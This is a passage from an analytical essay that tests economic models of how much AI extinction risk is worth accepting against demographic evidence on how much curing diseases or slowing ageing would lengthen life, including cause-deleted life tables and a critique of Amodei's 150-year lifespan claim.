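A prediction that AI will halve death rates is therefore very different from a prediction that people will live to 200, although Jones's model treats them as the same. The October 2025 slides introduce the halving with cures for cancer and heart disease, and halving total mortality is not an outlandish description of such progress. But the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* presents the same result as a willingness to gamble for "a chance to live to 200", which curing those two diseases would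 not give people.

### What can be said for the model

Jones states openly in the working paper that a death rate of 0.5% means a life expectancy of 200 years, and calls this "a large change". If AI did double lifespans, for example by slowing ageing, the argument about units would hold and the threshold would be much higher. According to SIEPR, Jones also cautions that none of the results are predictions or recommendations.

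The constant death rate also makes the model solvable in one line, so a reader can see how each assumption affects the answer. With a Gompertz curve, Jones would have to track the number of people at every age and find the threshold by computer simulation instead of with a formula. The simplification is reasonable for a paper about the difference between wealth and survival. It becomes a problem only when someone takes the 25–30% as the risk worth running for ordinary medical progress.

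Halving the death rate also makes the population in the model grow faster. The population grows at b − m, so if the birth rate stays the same, growth is half a percentage point higher forever. After a century there are exp(0.005 × 100) = 1.65 times as many people as there would otherwise have been, and the model includes the welfare of all of them. Part of the apparent value of a longer life is therefore the value of a larger population.

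Real populations wouldn't respond like this, because halving the death rate mostly prevents deaths among people too old to have more children. In the US life table, the share of newborns who reach 40 rises only from 96.4% to 98.2%. If women had as many children as before, each generation would be only 1 or 2% larger than it would have been, adding well under a tenth of a percentage point to annual population growth.

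Jones anticipates part of this objection with a different example, in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population once, with no lasting effect on growth, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. The result therefore depends on doubling the lifespan, but not on endless extra growth. If lifespan rises from 79 years to 87 instead, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 79/87, or 9%.

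The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could lead to lower thresholds.

### How later models treat mortality

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner leave individual deaths out of their main calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). Their m(t) is the chance per year that humanity dies out, and a successful launch brings faster growth but no extra years of life for anyone. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth, they find that a launch is worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

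The missing health benefits only partly explain why this threshold is so low. Growiec and Prettner also assume that a year of life is worth nothing when consumption is at the minimum for survival. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 2, people already have 99.998% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. In Jones's model, the figure is 6/7, or 86%.

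Growiec and Prettner do consider whether AI might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and describe this as equivalent to Jones's cut in mortality. In the equations, both lower the rate at which future welfare shrinks, but the two effects differ enormously in size. They argue that the other threats are too small to matter much, since natural risks alone would leave humanity hundreds of thousands of years or more. Individual people die at a rate of about 1% a year, so AI has far more room to reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner's reply therefore doesn't answer Jones's point about longer lives.

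Growiec and Prettner (2025) do include individual deaths in an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*. They assume that each person has a constant death rate, which economists call "perpetual youth", and concede that this is "not fully realistic". They study how the risk of death affects the weight people give to the future. A selfish person discounts for both their own death and human extinction. Someone who cares equally about all future members of their family discounts only for extinction, provided that births replace everyone who dies.

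The result depends heavily on what happens to births. If people live twice as long and the population stays the same size, half as many people are born. The total number of years lived doesn't change, so a planner who only adds up years gains nothing from longer lives. Jones's planner gains a great deal because the birth rate stays the same and the population grows. Bostrom's rule counts only people already alive, so future births don't affect it.

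*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) values the life that people have left. A 40-year-old has 40 more years, worth $10 million in total. If the danger comes in ten years, only 30 of those years remain to be lost, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. In this model, remaining life shrinks as people get older, unlike in the 2023 model.

That paper assumes AI will be developed and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the main estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The calculation includes no gain in lifespan from AI. Including one would raise the optimal spending, because people who could expect longer lives would have more to lose. The prospect of longer lives is therefore a reason to accept more risk if the only alternative is never to launch AI, but a reason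 to spend more on safety if the risk can still be reduced.

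## Ending disease: what removing causes of death would add

Jones's supposition that the death rate halves is modest next to what the heads of AI companies now predict. In a video for investors on 10 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026)). In September he had predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026)). Demis Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold and runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, wants to end all disease (WATTBA, *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026)).

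Critics have mostly attacked the timescale. Constantin quotes Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, as saying that such cures are impossible within ten years. Drug executives and doctors object that AI can't bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. If Amodei is right about the date, curing each of the biggest diseases would add a few years to people's lives, according to demographers' standard method.

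### How a cause-deleted life table works

A cause-deleted life table is a life table recalculated as if one cause of death no longer existed. It starts by splitting the death rate at each age into parts, one for each cause:

h(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h₃(x) + …

Survival depends on the sum of the death rates up to age x, so the survival curve splits into factors:

S(x) = S₁(x) · S₂(x) · S₃(x) · …

Here S₁(x) is the share of newborns who would reach age x if cause 1 were the only thing that could kill them. Removing cause 1 sets h₁ to zero at every age, so the survival curve becomes S(x)/S₁(x). The area under this curve is the new life expectancy.

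Life tables divide age into intervals, which allows a shortcut. If p is the chance of surviving an interval and r is the share of deaths in it due to the deleted cause, the new chance of surviving is p^(1 − r). The next table applies this to cancer, using the condensed US life table for 2024. The cancer shares are rounded, so the example is illustrative.

| Age | Survive the interval now | Share of deaths from cancer | Survive it without cancer | Alive at the end now | Alive at the end without cancer |
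|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.0% | 5% | 99.0% | 98,950 | 99,002 |
| 20–40 | 97.5% | 5% | 97.6% | 96,428 | 96,604 |
| 40–60 | 91.9% | 20% | 93.4% | 88,595 | 90,273 |
| 60–80 | 66.6% | 25% | 73.7% | 58,997 | 66,546 |
| 80–100 | 3.6% | 15% | 5.9% | 2,116 | 3,932 |

For instance, the chance of surviving from age 60 to 80 rises from 66.6% to 0.666^0.75 = 73.7%. Just subtracting a quarter of the deaths would give 74.9%, which is slightly too high because some of the people saved from cancer at 65 die of something else before 80.

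The area under the new curve, interpolated within the 20-year steps, is about 81.3 years, compared with 79.0 now. So ending cancer would add about 2.3 years. (Single-year steps would give a bit more, because cancer's share of deaths falls between 80 and 100, and the people it kills at 81 have more to gain than those it kills at 95.)

Cancer causes about 18% of the deaths in this table. If cancer were eliminated, the people it would have killed would live about 13 years longer on average and everyone else would gain nothing, so the average gain across the whole population would be only 2.3 years.

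### Official results for the main diseases

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare publishes these calculations every year. It put life expectancy in 2025 at 81.35 years for men and 87.33 for women. The next table gives its estimates of a newborn's chance of eventually dying of each cause and of the years that removing that cause would add.

| Cause removed | Men: chance of dying of it | Men: years gained | Women: chance of dying of it | Women: years gained |
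|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25.4% | 3.07 | 19.0% | 2.66 |
| Heart disease | 13.6% | 1.36 | 14.4% | 1.08 |
| Stroke | 6.0% | 0.64 | 6.3% | 0.55 |
| Pneumonia | 6.3% | 0.45 | 4.6% | 0.30 |
| "Old age" | 9.0% | 0.47 | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke together | 45.0% | 5.84 | 39.7% | 4.77 |

Removing most other causes would add even less. The ministry's *特定死因を除去した場合の平均余命の延びの推移*, a longer table of years gained by cause, lists gains for men of 0.24 years for liver disease, 0.15 for kidney failure, 0.12 for diabetes and 0.01 for tuberculosis. Suicide is an exception. Removing it would add 0.55 years for men, more than removing pneumonia, because many of those who die by suicide are young.

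*United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), the official American report, found that removing heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy in the US, compared with more than 3 for removing cancer. The data are about 25 years old, and deaths from heart disease have become less common since then.

If Amodei's four diseases disappeared, life expectancy in a rich country would therefore probably rise by five to ten years. That would also spare people a great deal of suffering, which a life table doesn't measure, but the gain is far less than the centuries in Bostrom's calculation. Removing cancer, heart disease and stroke would raise a Japanese boy's life expectancy from 81.35 years to 87.19. Under the simple go/no-go rule, that justifies a risk of extinction of at most 1 − 81.35/87.19, or 6.7%.

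### Why each disease adds so little

The main reason is the same as for Jones's halving. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, removing it shifts the Gompertz curve to the right by

ln(1/(1 − s))/b years,

where b is about 0.095. With a share of 25.4%, the formula gives 3.1 years, almost exactly the official estimate for cancer in Japanese men. For stroke in men it gives 0.65 years, and the official figure is 0.64.

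The formula is less accurate when a disease tends to kill people at younger or older ages than other causes do. For Japanese women, it gives 2.2 years for cancer, which is too low because cancer kills relatively early, and 1.6 years for heart disease, which is too high because heart disease kills relatively late. Dividing the years gained by the chance of dying of each disease shows that a woman saved from cancer lives another 14 years on average, and a woman saved from heart disease another 7.5.

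Older people gain less from a cure because they have less time left. Removing cancer, heart disease and stroke would add 4.77 years to the life expectancy of a Japanese man aged 65, 3.60 years at 75 and 1.47 years at 90. An estimate for newborns therefore overstates how many years people now alive would gain.

The table includes "old age", which Japanese doctors record as the cause when a very old person declines and dies without a specific disease to blame. It now accounts for 21.7% of women's expected deaths, up from 18.8% in 2021, yet removing it would add only 1.25 years. The gain is small because the calculation removes the diagnosis but leaves the effects of ageing. A woman of 93 who doesn't die of "old age" still has a 93-year-old's heart and lungs, so she soon dies of another cause.

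### The paradox of a cure for cancer

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz, whose entropy measure describes how strongly life expectancy responds to lower death rates, also applied the idea to single diseases. *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) discusses a problem raised by Conrad Taeuber, which Keyfitz calls the Taeuber paradox. Cancer then caused about 350,000 deaths a year in the US, or 18% of the total, so a cure would seem to lower the number of deaths by 18%. But everyone dies eventually, so a cure would also seem to make no difference in the long run.

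Both statements are partly right, for different periods. A cure would save about 30,000 people in its first month, and only about 24 of them would die of something else that month, so deaths would at first fall by nearly the full 18%. As the survivors aged, they would die of heart disease and other illnesses, and the number of deaths would rise most of the way back to its earlier level.

How far the death rate would climb back after a cure for cancer depends on how long the survivors live. At the death rates of 1964, removing cancer added 2.265 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men. In a stationary population the death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so a cure that would prevent 18% of deaths this year would lower the annual death rate by only about 3% in the long run.

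Older medical victories did more because they saved younger people. Keyfitz calculates the effect on life expectancy of preventing 1% of the deaths from each cause, in percent:

| Cause, US men | 1930 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Cancer | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Heart, circulatory and kidney disease | 0.064 | 0.084 |
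| All causes | 0.327 | 0.207 |

In 1930, preventing a death from tuberculosis typically gave someone decades of life. By 1964 little tuberculosis was left to prevent, and the remaining causes of death "crowd one on the other", as Keyfitz puts it. The total in the bottom row is Keyfitz's entropy, which fell by more than a third in 34 years.

Unlike the numbers from a cause-deleted life table, the numbers in this table can be added together, because they describe small improvements, which barely interact. Multiplying the cancer figure by 100 gives the right answer for a complete cure, 3%, but Keyfitz calls this a coincidence and warns that it doesn't work for heart disease.

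### When causes of death are not independent

All of these calculations assume that causes of death are independent, meaning that a person saved from cancer has the same risk of dying of other causes as anyone else of the same age and sex.

That is unlikely to be true. Smoking causes heart disease and emphysema as well as lung cancer, so a smoker cured of lung cancer is still at high risk from the other two. Obesity, poverty and general frailty also raise the risk of several diseases. Keyfitz expects this kind of dependence to be the most common and concludes that his figures are upper limits.

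Suppose that people saved from cancer have twice the usual death rate from everything else. Under the Gompertz law, they would then die at the rate of people 7.3 years older. An average American of 72 has roughly 14 years left, but one with twice the death rate has about 10. If the same proportion held for Japanese men, ending cancer would add a little over two years instead of three.

Other errors can make these estimates too low. Official statistics assign each death to one underlying cause, but diabetes, for example, also damages the heart and kidneys. Curing diabetes would prevent some deaths that doctors now record as heart disease, so it would probably add more than the 0.12 years in the Japanese table. Some biological processes also lower one risk while raising another. The body shuts down damaged cells before they can turn into tumours, but the build-up of these cells contributes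 to ageing. A person whose body does this readily might have a lower risk of cancer and a higher risk of other diseases.

Death records can't show which effect is larger, because each person dies only once. If a man dies of cancer at 70, nobody can observe when he would have had a heart attack. For cancer and heart disease, Keyfitz's view that the standard figures are too high seems more plausible, since the two diseases share many risk factors.

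He also suggests that if cancer and heart disease are just different effects of ageing in cells, curing one of them "may make little difference", and the right target is ageing itself. The causes listed on death certificates would then be a poor guide to what medicine needs to fix.

### Why the gains do not add up

Adding up the small gains from removing each cause of death is the wrong way to estimate what ending disease would add. The sum can't reach 1,400 years, and so the results so far make ending disease seem disappointing.

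In the Japanese table, the separate gains for men from removing cancer, heart disease and stroke add up to 5.07 years, but removing all three together adds 5.84. For women, the separate gains add up to 4.29 years and the combined gain is 4.77. As with the deaths of 20-year-olds, removing one cause adds more when the others are rarer.

This effect is small for three diseases but becomes large when few causes of death remain. Suppose two diseases each cause 45% of deaths at every age. Curing either one multiplies the death rate by 0.55 and adds 6.3 years. Curing both leaves a tenth of the original death rate and adds 24.2 years, nearly twice the 12.6 years from adding the two separate gains. The second cure therefore adds 17.9 years, nearly three times as much as the first.

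The number of years a disease takes from people therefore depends on which other diseases still exist. Curing cancer adds two or three years if heart disease is still common, but could add decades if cancer were the last disease to be cured.

The next table shows how life expectancy would rise from 79 years as medicine removed a larger share of the death rate at every age. The last row instead replaces today's death rates with Bostrom's constant 0.07% a year.

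| Share of the death rate removed | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| None | 79 years |
| 25% | 82 years |
| 50% | 86 years |
| 75% | 94 years |
| 90% | 103 years |
| 99% | 127 years |
| 99.9% | 152 years |
| Everything except a constant 0.07% a year | 1,430 years |

Even if the death rate were cut by 99.9%, people would live only about 150 years, because the remaining rate would still double about every seven years. For people to live 1,430 years, the doubling would have to stop.

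This makes "ending all disease" an ambiguous promise. Falls cause roughly 2% of deaths among Americans over 65. Suppose medicine cured every disease but bones and balance still deteriorated as they do now, and falls kept killing people at 2% of today's total death rate at every age. Life expectancy would rise by ln(50)/0.095 = 41 years, to about 120. If ending disease also meant that people kept young bones and quick reflexes, life expectancy would exceed a thousand years. The two readings differ by a factor of more than ten, although nearly the same diseases would disappear from death certificates under both.

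### What would happen to the number of deaths

The difference is just as large for annual deaths, which would fall from about 62 million to under 6 million if everyone had Bostrom's death rate of 0.07%.

Circulatory disease and cancer together cause nearly half of all deaths worldwide, so ending them would at first cut annual deaths by nearly half. That reduction would shrink over time, because the survivors would go on ageing and eventually die of other causes. Halving the death rate at every age adds about 7 years of life. In a stationary population, where size and age structure stay constant, this would raise life expectancy from 73 years to 80 and lower the overall death rate by only about 9% in the long run.

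At a constant 0.07%, by contrast, deaths per person fall by 91% and stay there, because the people saved this year are no more likely to die next year, or in fifty years, than anyone else. Taeuber's paradox therefore disappears when people stop ageing.

### What people die of worldwide

Which of these paths AI could take depends partly on what people die of now. According to the newest Global Burden of Disease estimates, in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, 60.0 million people died in 2023. The table below divides these deaths into broad causes. The circulatory disease figure comes from Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*, and the cancer figure comes from the project's 2025 paper *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023*.

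| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Share | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition | 10.3 million | 17% | Access to existing medicine |
| Cancer | 10.4 million | 17% | Lack of effective drugs |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 19.2 million | 32% | Ageing, and access to existing medicine |
| All others, such as lung disease, diabetes, dementia and injuries | 20.1 million | 34% | Mixed |

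The last column is a rough judgement, and most diseases have more than one obstacle. Ageing drives cancer nearly as much as it drives heart disease, since deaths from both rise about equally fast with age. But about 42% of cancer deaths are also due to known, avoidable risks such as tobacco, according to the cancer paper. Scimex reports that high blood pressure is the largest contributor to circulatory disease, although cheap pills for it have existed for decades.

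The evidence on AI also varies from group to group. A few trials have measured deaths, but most have measured something that might eventually prevent them. Many impressive results have so far come only from laboratory or computer studies.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Deaths in the first group fell from 15.1 million in 2000 to 10.3 million in 2023, even though the world's population grew by nearly two billion. Deaths from HIV/AIDS fell from 1.5 million to 0.8 million. Most of this progress came from vaccines, bed nets, HIV drugs and better nutrition before modern AI existed, so delivering treatments that already work can prevent many deaths.

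The average age at death in rich countries is about 75 for men and 81 for women, but in sub-Saharan Africa it is between 36 and 38, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. This gap exaggerates the difference in health, because Africa's population is much younger. Preventing a child's death from malaria adds far more years than preventing a heart attack at 80, so sub-Saharan Africa, with 17% of deaths, accounts for a larger share of the years that medicine could save.

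AI might help where doctors are scarce. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an assistant built on one of OpenAI's models in 15 Nairobi clinics. The assistant checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. The trial wasn't designed to detect a difference in deaths, which are rare in ordinary clinics. A correct diagnosis also won't save a patient if the clinic has run out of the drug they need.

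### Deaths that need new drugs

For cancer and many rarer diseases, researchers hope AI will design drugs that people couldn't find on their own. The best-known clinical result is for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

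In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the drug on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 among the 17 on a placebo. This is a real effect in people, which most AI-designed drugs have not shown. But the groups were tiny, and the average improvement at the highest dose could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres. The trial was also far too short to show whether patients lived longer.

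The wider record is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of these drugs passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% succeeded in phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is roughly the usual rate. The phase II sample was very small, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Still, the pattern makes sense, because AI seems to be good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties, but even a well-designed molecule fails if scientists have misunderstood the disease, which phase II often reveals.

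Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs, is at an earlier stage. WATTBA reports that in November 2026 the company raised $5 billion and began a partnership with the drug maker Merck, but had not yet tested a drug in people. The funding shows that investors expect a lot, but it isn't evidence about how many patients will survive.

Anthropic's own examples are mostly about research too. According to Constantin, its founders' letter to investors says that its AI can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That would bring a successful drug to patients somewhat sooner, but most of a trial is spent waiting to see what happens to the people in it. Mion describes another example, in which Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that might lead to a new method of gene editing. Its function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's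 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Discoveries like this could be very valuable, but nobody can yet estimate how many years of life they would add.

Earlier diagnosis may help sooner than new drugs. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. Its main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it had cancers that turned up between screenings, often because the earlier screening had missed them. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI is no worse, and AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. It will take years to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer as a result.

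### Deaths that come with ageing

The number of deaths can hide progress against diseases of old age. According to Scimex, deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose from 13.1 million in 1990 to 19.2 million in 2023, yet death rates from heart disease and stroke have fallen for people of a given age. The number rose because there are more people now, and more of them live long enough to develop heart disease, partly because medicine has saved them from other causes of death.

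Some of the best clinical evidence for AI is in this area, from a trial that counted deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 16,000 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated their risk of dying. It warned a randomly chosen half of the doctors when a patient's risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of those doctors' patients had died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients.

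This would mean about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, from a cheap test that hospitals already perform. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reduction in the death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and a hospital that already watches its patients closely might gain less. The software only identified which patients needed attention, and doctors then used existing treatments.

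The trial also didn't measure how many years the patients gained. Someone with an alarming electrocardiogram probably has other illnesses and a higher death rate than most people of the same age, and a cause-deleted life table overstates the benefit for such patients. If one of them survives the 90 days and dies two years later, the trial counts a death prevented, but average life expectancy hardly changes.

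## Amodei's 150 years: a second doubling of life expectancy

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also suggested that AI could double the human lifespan to 150 years, a much larger gain than the five to ten years that ending today's main diseases would probably add. He argued that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling in the 21st would be "on trend", and that AI could deliver the 21st century's medical progress in 5 to 10 years.

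Past trends point to a life expectancy of roughly 100 to 110 after another century of progress. A new kind of medicine could raise it to 150, but Amodei gives little evidence that it will. Five to ten years would also be very little time to prove that a treatment slows ageing, though researchers could prove much faster that one reverses it.

### What Amodei has predicted since

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei uses this term for millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He describes his medical predictions as guesses made without a rigorous method, and says that on an aggressive timeline they would all come true within 7 to 12 years of the essay (2031 to 2036).

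He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he reasoned that if doubling the human lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, doing it in five to ten with AI is "not at all crazy". He also spoke of doubling the lifespan on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). His predictions of September and November 2026 were about curing diseases rather than lengthening life.

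In between, he agreed in an August 2026 post with the criticism that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered" on their big promises. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes the post.

The essay also mixes two meanings of "lifespan". The rise from 40 to 75 is in average lifespan, but the evidence from animals concerns maximum lifespan, the age that the longest-lived individuals reach. *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2020) reports that the human maximum has risen much more slowly than the average, by about 0.12 years per year, or 12 years per century.

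### Where the trend leads

An increase in life expectancy from 40 to 75 is a gain of 35 years, or 88%. Amodei extrapolates the percentage gain. Another 88% would bring life expectancy to 141, which he rounds up to 150, whereas another 35 years would bring it only to 110.

The historical record fits the second method better. In 2002, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen along an almost straight line since 1840. Vaupel and colleagues extend the line to 2016. It rises by almost 2.5 years per decade, from 46 years for Swedish women to just over 87 for Japanese women. If life expectancy had grown by a constant percentage, the yearly gains would have increased over time, but they stayed roughly the same.

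The next table shows where several versions of the trend would lead after another hundred years. The calculations are illustrative.

| What continues for a century | Starting point | Life expectancy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage increase as in the 20th century | 75 | 141 |
| The same number of years as in the 20th century | 75 | 110 |
| The record for the best country, 2.5 years per decade | 87 | 112 |
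| US death rates falling by 2% a year at every age | 79 | 100 |

The last row uses a figure from Amodei's essay. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so ordinary science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He is right, because a century of such declines would leave cancer death rates at 13% of their present level (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). But if every other cause of death declined just as fast, the Gompertz law implies a gain of ln(1/0.13)/0.095, or about 21 years, which would raise American life expectancy to about 100.

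At 2.5 years per decade, Japanese women's life expectancy would take another 250 years to reach 150. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* extends the 20th-century trend for the whole world and finds that global life expectancy would be 91 in 2100 and wouldn't pass 150 until the middle of the 24th century. Amodei says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be more than enough to reach 150 on a linear trend. But his main prediction is 50 to 100 years of progress, which would add only 12 to 25 years of life.

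If human scientists would double life expectancy by 2100 without AI, many children born today would benefit anyway. Even at current American death rates, about 70% of them would still be alive in 2100, when they would be in their seventies. So anyone who accepts the trend argument should also use a baseline much higher than today's 79 years for the young when modeling AI risk. AI would mainly help people who are too old to wait for the same discoveries.

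### Which ages produced the gain

The trend also hides a change in whose lives medicine was saving. Demographers measure this by dividing a gain in life expectancy between age groups, with a method that Eduardo Arriaga published in 1984. It compares an old life table with a new one. Let S₁(x) be the share of newborns who reach age x in the old table, and let e₁(x) and e₂(x) be the remaining life expectancy at that age in the old and new tables. The gain due to lower death rates between ages x and y is

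S₁(x)·[e₂(x) − e₁(x)] − S₁(y)·[e₂(y) − e₁(y)].

The first term counts the years gained from lower death rates after age x, and the second subtracts those gained after age y, leaving the years gained from lower death rates between x and y. The gains for all the age groups add up to exactly the total rise in life expectancy.

The next table applies the method to the US between 1900–02 and 2024. The early figures are rounded from the official life table, which covered only the states that registered deaths reliably, so the calculation is only illustrative.

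| Age group | Share reaching this age, 1900–02 | Years left at its start, 1900–02 | Years left at its start, 2024 | Years added to life expectancy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 100% | 49.2 | 79.0 | 13.8 | 46% |
| 5–20 | 82% | 55.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 10% |
| 20–40 | 77% | 42.8 | 59.7 | 4.8 | 16% |
| 40–60 | 66% | 28.3 | 41.0 | 4.1 | 14% |
| 60–80 | 48% | 14.8 | 23.6 | 3.7 | 12% |
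| 80+ | 13% | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 2% |

For ages 60 to 80, for example, the formula gives 0.48 × 8.8 − 0.13 × 4.1 = 3.7 years. Nearly half of the whole gain came from children under five, and 72% from people under 40. (The US rise from 49 to 79 is also well short of a doubling. Repeating that percentage would give 127 years.)

Few of those early deaths are left to prevent. If nobody died before 50 and death rates after 50 stayed the same, life expectancy would be 50 plus the remaining life expectancy at 50. In 1900–02 that was 50 + 21 = 71 years, 22 more than the actual figure, but in 2024 it was about 50 + 32 = 82, only 3 more. Even if medicine prevented all of these early deaths, 50-year-olds would have to live another 100 years on average, instead of 32, for life expectancy to reach 150.

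Still, progress didn't stop when child deaths became rare. Vaupel and colleagues find that before 1950 the gains came mostly from infants, children and younger adults, whereas now they come largely from people over 65 and especially over 80. A Swedish woman of 85 had a 17% chance of dying within a year in 1950 and a 7% chance in 2018. The paper also compares people in 2016 with younger people who had the same risk of death in 1966:

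| A woman aged 70 in 2016 | had the same risk of death as a woman in 1966 aged |
|---|---|
| Japan | 55 |
| France | 59 |
| Sweden | 63 |
| US | 63 |

Across the countries and ages in the paper, people gained about a decade over those 50 years. Another century at that pace would add about 20 years to life expectancy, about the same as the calculation based on cancer gives.

The oldest people have gained least. Economics from the Top Down reports that worldwide, a 100-year-old could expect another 1.1 years of life in 1950 and 1.5 years in 2023. In data from all countries since 1950, a 50-year rise in life expectancy is associated with only a halving of the death rate at age 99. If lives keep getting longer, a growing share of deaths will occur at these ages, where death rates have been hard to reduce.

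### Whether life expectancy is near a limit

Demographers disagree about whether even the straight line can continue. The best-known recent sceptic is S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues, *Nature Aging*, 2024) examined survival from 1990 to 2019 in the US, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Italy and France).

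Olshansky and his colleagues found that life expectancy was still rising but more slowly, while ages at death were becoming more alike. Sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports that they think no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Only 2.1% of Americans would reach that age at present death rates, so Olshansky's ceiling leaves room for much ordinary progress, but not for a life expectancy of 150. The researchers consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

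Vaupel and colleagues reach a very different forecast by assuming that life expectancy keeps rising by 2 years per decade, the average for France, Japan, Sweden and the US since the middle of the 20th century. On that assumption, half of children born in 2015 will live to at least 108 in Japan, 105 in France and 100 in the US. They warn that forecasts are very uncertain, and that life expectancy might hardly rise or might rise much faster than before.

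The two camps rely partly on different measures. Vaupel's line follows whichever country has the highest life expectancy, so it can keep rising when a new leader overtakes an old one that has slowed down. Olshansky follows particular populations, so his method shows a slowdown sooner. But his 29-year period is short compared with a trend that began in 1840.

Vaupel's side can point to a long history of failed limits on life expectancy. At the end of the 20th century, United Nations projections still included a fixed limit, and some scholars put the limit at 85. Vaupel and colleagues quote Olshansky as once saying that average lifespans could "possibly" go from 80 to 85. Japanese women have passed 85, but the average for Japanese men and women together was still about 84 in 2025, so Olshansky's limit has held up better than most. He told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted in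 1990 that gains would start to slow early in the 21st century.

Newer figures also support him. Japanese women had a life expectancy of just over 87 years in 2016 and 87.33 in 2025. That is a gain of less than a third of a year in nine years, compared with more than two years under the old trend. The pandemic may explain part of the shortfall, but forecasts that track people by birth year also point to slower gains. A return to gains of 2.5 years per decade now looks less likely than a continued slowdown, at least without new medicine.

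Maximum lifespan is weaker evidence for either side. William Mair, a biologist at Harvard, notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that it didn't rise between 1990 and 2019, although average lifespan did. But the maximum depends on a single person. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122, still holds the record, and one earlier record lasted 52 years. Vaupel and colleagues cite two estimates, 20% and 75%, of the chance that someone would have broken Calment's record within about 20 years.

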